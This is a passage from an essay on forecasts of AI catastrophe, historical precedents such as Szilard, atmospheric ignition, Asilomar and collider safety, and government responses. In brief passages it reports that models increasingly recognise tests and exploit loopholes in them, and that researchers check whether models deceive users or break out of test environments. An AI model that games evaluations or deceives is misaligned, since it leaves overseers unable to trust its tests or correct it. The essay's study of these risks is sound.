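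These answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. When they assumed AI would remain a capable assistant, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. When they assumed it would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median was 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

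LEAP also included a question about the chance of an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, slightly above the experts' 62% and twice the public's 35%. So the low extinction estimates superforecasters gave in 2022 do not seem to come from a general belief that AI is harmless. Many superforecasters and experts expect serious accidents but doubt that any would kill hundreds of millions of people.

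Another group of experts gave much higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 types of AI risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was. Assuming that organisations and governments took no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for that risk was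 12%.

The Delphi study's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is about 70 times the LEAP panel's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Delphi study counted anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things such as democracy. An AI-assisted crime wave might qualify without killing anyone. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a trial run showed that some risks already cost more than that each year.

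The study by Saeri and colleagues also reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. The experts in the study rated only the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. The researchers acknowledge this and add that experts on AI risk may be less accurate forecasters than people with a record of accurate forecasts. The study is more useful for ranking risks than for estimating the chance of disaster.

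### Asking the machines

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a website that publishes forecasts by AI models. Each week, four leading models search the web and submit probabilities with their reasons. The headline figure is the median of the four. The first headline probabilities of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, with AI as the immediate cause, were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times that of the LEAP experts, but the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

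In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) used a simpler method with more models. He asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no time frame, and the models could not search the web. Their median answer was 10%, and nine out of ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

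The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because they were trained on much of the same text, including published estimates of this risk. Experts, surveys or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of their explanations. A model that only repeated published estimates would answer about 10% whether the true danger was large or small. However, Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher answers, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7% at the cheap end to about 13% at the expensive end. He suggests testing whether the answers would stay the same if developers removed published estimates from the training data.

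This table sets out the main results:

| Project | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP | AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP | AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
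| AIRO | Four AI models | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.47% |
| AIRO | Four AI models | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | 6% |
| Delphi study | AI risk specialists | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Language-model survey | 241 AI models | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |

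A minister who wants to use one of these figures has to choose an outcome and a deadline first. For example, the break-even point of about 1.2% given earlier lies between the LEAP experts' figures for 2030 and 2050, so the choice of deadline determines whether the forecast is above or below it.

### Forecasts that events have settled

Nobody can yet check these probabilities, but some of the same people also made predictions about the near future. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across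 this question and three about tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

Over all the settled questions, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts expected the most. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, where they were right. Neither individual participants nor the median forecast of the whole group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although the median was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecast.

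AI has continued to exceed most predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts, including mistaken ones of his own, with 18 months of progress. As a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score was 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published a solution to one, found by AI, in September 2026.

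Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd had already argued in 2025 that AI might match humans by 2030, so he had a reason to favor this result, but anyone can check the formal forecasts he cites.

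These errors concern what AI can do, but forecasters have been better at predicting how much it changes society. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor would see this as support for their view that test scores are a poor guide to AI's effects. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it hardly mattered, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

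Events have therefore tested only part of the argument about extinction. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, so officials have reason to give more weight to the 5% figure than to the 1% figure. But nothing that has happened so far shows whether either figure is right.

### AI forecasters and their limits

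AI models may soon be the best forecasters available, which would make projects like AIRO more important. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with superforecasters on questions about topics such as share prices, conflicts and elections. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. For the first time, an AI system also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

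Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the people who made them rarely updated them and worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Some AI systems may also have copied prediction markets. When GPT-4.5 was shown market prices, its forecasts matched them almost perfectly. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price they were given. The criticism therefore applies to the test as much as to the AI systems.

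Other comparisons suggest that the gap has nearly closed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview by Metaculus, shows professional forecasters beating AI systems by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers January to April 2026, the professionals were still narrowly ahead. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

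He also explains why this may not help with AI policy. The best human and AI forecasters still underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first, and ministers' questions are usually of this kind, such as how much a licensing law would reduce the danger. The people Alexander spoke to expected the models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

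Language models may also be weak at forecasting sudden change. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks* summarises a paper in which more capable models tended to make worse forecasts on problems where growth speeds up or a trend suddenly breaks, such as simulated epidemics. If that result holds up, it would be a serious problem for predictions about superintelligence, because the people who fear it expect such a break.

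### From settled questions to extinction

The tournament offers the only direct evidence on whether people who predict the near future accurately tend to hold a particular view of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared their long-term estimates. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate participants were as divided as everyone else, so the results give a minister no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.1% to one of 10%, or the reverse. The test was weak, because it had only 38 questions and the participants differed little in accuracy.

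In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk worked together to find questions that could be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. A worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a sceptical group gave 0.12%. Both groups expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow this gap by only about one percentage point, so most of their disagreement was about things they did not expect to learn by 2030.

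Forecasters' accuracy on AI disasters of increasing size would be more convincing evidence. LEAP already covers events that kill 50 people, and AIRO includes harms equivalent to 100,000 deaths. If some forecasters accurately predicted how often small AI accidents happened, and then how often larger ones did, officials would have good reason to trust them on the next size up. This method would still require extrapolating from the largest disaster on record to extinction, as titotal's calculation for terrorism did, and the record would grow only as people were harmed.

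Researchers can avoid that problem by using simulated worlds. According to Alexander, the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations over thousands of years. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point, count how often a civilisation collapses and compare this with the forecasts. They can also change one decision and measure its effect, which is impossible in the real world. Forecasters who accurately predicted rare collapses in many unfamiliar games would show some of the skill that extinction forecasts require. But the game's rules are fixed, and much of the dispute about superintelligence is over which real-world rules would still apply.

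The tournament's next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, supports continuing to collect such forecasts by pointing to economics, where surveys of professional forecasters since the 1960s have let central banks see how expectations about inflation and growth have changed. A government that kept similar records on AI could at least find out whether forecasters change their estimates when the evidence changes, and in which direction.

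## How earlier predictions of this kind turned out

Forecasters have kept systematic records of predictions about AI for only a few years, but scientists have warned for much longer that a discovery could transform or destroy the world. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. Historians know a good deal about five later episodes, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite some of them.

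### Rutherford, Szilard and nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting that people who expected to get power from atoms were talking "moonshine". Today in Science History reproduces a report from The Times in which he dismisses the idea without qualification. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to what physicists then knew.

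Rutherford had good reason for doubt. His laboratory had recently split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton needed a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. Three of the five American scientists whose reactions Badash and colleagues describe agreed with him. In 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions.

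Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech and thought about it as he walked around London. He realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. The eightieth round of such a chain reaction would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly as many as in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford's calculation did not apply to this process, because nuclei do not repel neutrons and the reaction would produce its own neutrons.

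Szilard had no evidence that any element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea secret. His first candidate, beryllium, did not work, and neither did indium. In the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. About a month later, after learning that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his request.

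Some physicists were doubtful about nuclear chain reactions. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that Enrico Fermi's response to the idea was "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, about 10%, though his colleague Isidor Rabi did not think 10% was remote. In Chicago in December 1942, Fermi produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

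Leo Szilard had less influence on governments than the popular story suggests, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by Katja Grace. He and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American bomb project. Szilard also persuaded many physicists to keep sensitive results secret. The secrecy largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper, whose publication led several countries to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

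Rutherford was right about the method he had analysed, but it was a mistake to treat his analysis as a guide to undiscovered methods. A government that ignored Szilard in 1934 would still not have been foolish, because his patent relied partly on particles that nobody had shown to exist. Other hopes for atomic energy came to nothing. In 1900, for example, an American chemist wondered whether people would soon light their bicycles with radium.

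### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released might make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division of the American bomb project, recalled in a 1991 interview that Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe said that he meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition incredibly unlikely (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

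Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue with the bomb while others calculated the risk, because they feared Germany would build one first. A similar question reached Hitler. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be kept under control, and that Hitler was not pleased.

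Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a report dated August 1946. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post on the website LessWrong, explains their method:

1. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most powerful likely reaction.
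2. They worked out how much energy this would add to the air at each temperature.
3. They worked out how much energy the air would lose at that temperature, because its electrons would give off radiation that escaped.
4. They compared the two. The loss was always greater, by a factor of at least 1.6.

To start the reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees. The first atomic bomb, tested at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945, was about 100 million times too weak to do this. Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately exaggerated the danger, so the true safety margin was probably larger than their figure of 1.6. Later measurements suggest that nitrogen fuses at most half as easily as they assumed. They still called for more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

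The date of the report has caused confusion. Jason Matheny, then director of the Georgetown research centre CSET, wrote that physicists did the calculations only after the Trinity test. Bethe said he did his in 1942 and that the answer was absolutely clear before the test. References to an unpublished 1943 report on the subject by Konopinski and Teller support Bethe's account.

The best-known figure from this episode is even less reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine article based on a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. The 1946 report contains no such probability. Bethe said that Buck had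 completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the calculations. Later accounts have also changed the number. Both Horgan and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* give it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

Soon after the war, Time quoted Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition of the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely". In the 1970s he wrote that it had never been a matter of probability and was "simply impossible". Both statements can be true, because although the laws of physics ruled out ignition, a physicist in 1942 could reasonably have allowed for a small chance that the group had misunderstood those laws or made a mistake.

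The physicists were right about ignition, but nuclear scientists made a serious error in the Castle Bravo test of March 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how a hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. The designers' calculations had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

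### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments like his and on any that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and researchers seem to have complied.

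In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA experiments, which nobody knew how to calculate. They sorted the experiments by how risky they seemed and recommended resuming most of the work with precautions to match. The riskier experiments would require special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines for the research it funded, and banned a few types of experiment.

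Researchers then tested the fears by giving mice bacteria that carried DNA from a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Other studies found that the usual laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

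James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. But the absence of an epidemic does not prove that the letter was a mistake, because successful prevention looks like a false alarm, a problem often called the prevention paradox. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A real danger would cause a disaster 90% of the time without precautions and 10% of the time with them. If no disaster happens, the official should lower the estimate to about 9% if nobody took precautions, but only to about 47% if everyone did.

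The years after the NIH relaxed its rules are therefore more informative than the years before. Laboratories did far more of these experiments with weaker precautions, and no epidemic followed, so the original fear was probably exaggerated. The scientists of 1974 could not have known this, and their strictest measure lasted only about seven months. The pause on AI that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades, so the minor drawbacks of the Asilomar restrictions are a poor guide to the drawbacks of such a pause.

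Asilomar also dealt mainly with accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building up a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. American officials could not have predicted what Soviet leaders would do from experiments on mice.

### Joy, Drexler and self-replicating machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one took 1,000 seconds to copy itself and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. With enough material, they would weigh more than the earth in less than two days. People called this the "grey goo" problem.

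Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a much larger audience in April 2000 with his Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups cause destruction that had once required a state, because all three could produce things that copied themselves. He wanted people to give up research that was too dangerous. No major government did so, and the United States greatly increased its spending on nanotechnology, though most of that money went to work unrelated to self-replicating machines.

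Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines could not work. He thought that a machine would have to hold many atoms in place at once to control a chemical reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied in an exchange published in 2003 that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

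Neither man had an experiment that could settle the matter. Smalley's objection was narrower than the calculation about the atmosphere because it applied only to a particular way of building the machines. Rutherford's objection to atomic energy was limited in the same way.

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone could make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It focused much more on tiny manufactured particles, which companies were already putting into products and which might be toxic. It recommended that regulators treat these particles as new chemicals and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. Drexler himself co-wrote a paper that year arguing that factories would not need self-replicating machines and that nobody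 was likely to make a runaway one by accident. He still worried that someone might build one on purpose.

Nobody has built a nanoscale manufacturing machine of this kind so far, and Yudkowsky's prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010 failed. It is less clear whether the machines are impossible or too few people have tried to make them. A committee of America's National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing could eventually do. The British report was still useful to ministers, because they needed to decide what to regulate in the next few years and could do that without knowing what was possible in the next century.

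### Particle colliders and flawed arguments

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new particle collider in New York State, members of the public asked whether it might destroy the earth. Ord and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The collider might create a black hole. It might make a particle of "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might push empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

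Brookhaven asked a group of physicists to review the danger. They argued mainly that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the moon or the stars. Many of those collisions were more energetic than anything a collider could produce. One analysis that contributed to the review estimated the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The collider started in 2000.

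Five years later Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning, now called an observer selection effect. People can look back only from a world that has survived. Suppose 1,000 planets each run an experiment with a 50% chance of destroying them. About 500 would survive, and everyone on those planets would see a perfect safety record, just as they would if the risk had been 1%. The earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Other stars are better evidence about strange matter, because people could see it destroy a distant star. They are not evidence about a change in empty space, because it would arrive as fast as the light that revealed it.

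Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the age of the earth. If such disasters were common, most observers would live early in the universe's history, before one reached them. But the earth formed fairly late compared with similar planets, so the disasters must be rare. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year. The danger turned out to be even smaller than the review had reported, but Brookhaven had relied on a flawed argument for five years.

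Physicists had argued before that a runaway nuclear reaction was impossible because it would already have happened. Soon after the First World War, Rutherford told a friend not to worry about runaway atomic explosions, because if they were possible they would have happened long ago. In 1939 Otto Frisch, who helped explain how uranium splits, first thought a chain reaction was impossible because uranium deposits still existed. He was wrong, because a reactor needs uranium arranged in a way not found in today's deposits.

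Ord and colleagues used the collider debate to make a more general point. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. To find the overall probability, officials also have to allow for the chance that it is not. With *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the formula is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks strong, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. With the world population at about 6.5 billion when the paper appeared, this would have meant an expected loss of about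 6,500 lives.

The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. The strange-matter analysis for Brookhaven had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

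The weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk in the example is only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that this is the hardest number to find, but argue that people who want to use a very low one should have to defend it. They also deny that their reasoning would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can explain how dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so.

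The best protection against an error in one safety argument is to have several arguments that do not depend on each other. CERN, the European physics laboratory, took this approach with the Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments about any black holes it might make, all of which would have to fail for the collider to be dangerous. First, the black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the earth would have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago and survived. Third, even if that was wrong, the survival of dense old stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

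Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The paper objects that the chance of an error in the reasoning must be far larger. Opponents went to court in the United States and Europe but failed to stop the collider. It began colliding particles in 2009 and has not harmed the earth. This only weakly supports the safety reports, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would almost certainly have done no harm either.

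The formula matters less for the probabilities that most of the worried AI researchers give. Ord and colleagues note that allowing for a small chance of error might raise an estimate from 10% to 10.001%, which would make no practical difference.

The formula changes extreme estimates, high or low, much more than moderate ones. Suppose an argument about AI has a 10% chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. An adviser whose argument gives one in a million should then report about 1%, and Yampolskiy's 99.99% would fall to about 91%. The science behind arguments about AI is much less settled than the science behind those about black holes, so a 10% chance of a flaw is probably too low.

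### What five cases can and cannot support

None of the four feared disasters happened, but this is only weak evidence that such warnings are usually false. If each disaster had independently had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all four would still have been about 66%. The evidence is weaker still because no one would be left to look back on a disaster that had killed everyone.

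The choice of cases also affects the result. People remember Szilard because he was right, and they remember the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere because the story is dramatic. No one has a complete list of predictions that a technology would transform or end the world, including the forgotten ones, so nobody can work out what share came true. Yudkowsky and Soares write about Szilard, and a sceptic can answer with grey goo, but each is one case picked from an unknown number.

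Comparing the reasoning behind these predictions is more useful than counting how many came true. Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air depended on physical laws, which are the same in every country and hold regardless of anyone's motives. Physicists could therefore exaggerate every danger in their calculation and still show that ignition would not happen. The collider reviews also relied on physical laws, though some were less well tested.

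In October 1945, Teller told Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that its real danger lay "in human behavior". Physicists could not calculate what people would do with the bomb, and more than 80 years later nobody has a calculation that rules out nuclear war.

Predictions of extinction from AI are closer to predictions of nuclear war than to the question of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They depend on what companies build, whether governments stop them and how well safeguards work. They also depend on how an AI system would respond to attempts to control it, a problem that did not arise with nitrogen in the atmosphere. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark, who now works on AI safety, wants companies to calculate the chance of losing control of an advanced AI, as Compton supposedly did for the bomb. A company would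 have to state its assumptions to do this. But it would have no tested theory of AI behaviour to base the calculation on, so most of the uncertainty would be in the part of Ord's formula that covers flawed arguments.

In a comment on a 2026 petition, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao worried that competition with China would lead developers to take terrible risks. Zhao compared them to the makers of the atomic bomb, who Zhao said tested it despite thinking it might ignite the atmosphere. According to the LessWrong post, the physicists had ruled this out before the test, which is probably right. But Compton and Oppenheimer continued the project in 1942 before the question was settled, because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Zhao's worry about competition therefore has better historical support than the story about the test.

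Recombinant DNA is the most helpful precedent for the parts of the argument about AI that can be tested. Researchers can check whether a model will deceive its users or break out of a test environment, as biologists checked whether modified bacteria would infect mice. But the biologists could experiment on the kind of bacteria people feared, and nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence. This is why MIRI doubts that tests on today's models reveal much about one.

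## How governments have responded to predictions about AI

Since 2023, governments have set up bodies to study AI's dangers, signed declarations about them and, in a few places, passed laws that bind the companies building AI. Most of these measures deal with harms much smaller than human extinction, such as a cyberattack or a weapon made with AI's help, because lawmakers can define these harms and inspectors can look for signs of them. No major government bases its AI policy on a probability of extinction.

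### Studying the danger

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether leading models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether people might lose control of the models. The tests check the mechanisms behind predictions of catastrophe but do not estimate how likely one is. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model. The work fits best with the view that governments should act on evidence, but if-then commitments also depend on it, because someone has to detect the warning signs that trigger them.

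The National Risk Register, Britain's public list of emergencies the country might face, is an older way of dealing with dangers that are hard to forecast. For each danger, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones. In the 2023 edition, they scored its impact from 1 to 5 and put its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood covered the next five years. The method combines rough probabilities with planning for the worst. It guides public bodies but places no duty on AI companies.

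Officials don't have to choose between 6% and 20%, because both fall in the same band, but the bands would not settle the argument about AI. Hubinger's 10% over a decade, spread evenly, is about 5% over five years, on the border between the third and fourth bands. The LEAP experts' 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 falls in the second. The impact scores are a bigger problem. The highest score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same as one that killed everyone. Officials who thought extinction highly unlikely would have left it out before scoring anything. In 2023, officials listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem, and gave it no worst-case scenario of its own.

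In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act covers events that could set back civilisation worldwide, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and threats from new technologies. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to collect expert estimates of how likely such events are over the next 30 years and how bad they would be. They must also plan how to meet people's basic needs after such an event.

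RAND published the assessment in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. Its researchers studied asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI, and concluded that all of these risks were growing except those from space and volcanoes. Because they had no past AI catastrophes to count, they treated AI mainly as something that could make the other risks worse. Congress had asked for probabilities, which people who favour expected-value reasoning would want. But the plan for meeting basic needs is a resilience measure, and it would be useful whatever the probabilities were.

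*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the study with the widest official backing. It is the second edition of a review that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps to run its secretariat. Its writers had full control over the text, which contains no policy recommendations. It is meant to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

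The review combines forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute with scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Bengio and colleagues think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly level off, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. They also report that models have become harder to test reliably before release because they more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. A government that relies on such tests may therefore miss dangerous abilities.

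Sayash Kapoor helped write the review, and Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers. People who disagree sharply about restricting AI can thus work on the same account of the evidence, though it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor.

The United Nations has since appointed its own panel of 40 experts, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments now have two shared accounts of the danger, neither of which includes policy advice.

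### From Bletchley to New Delhi

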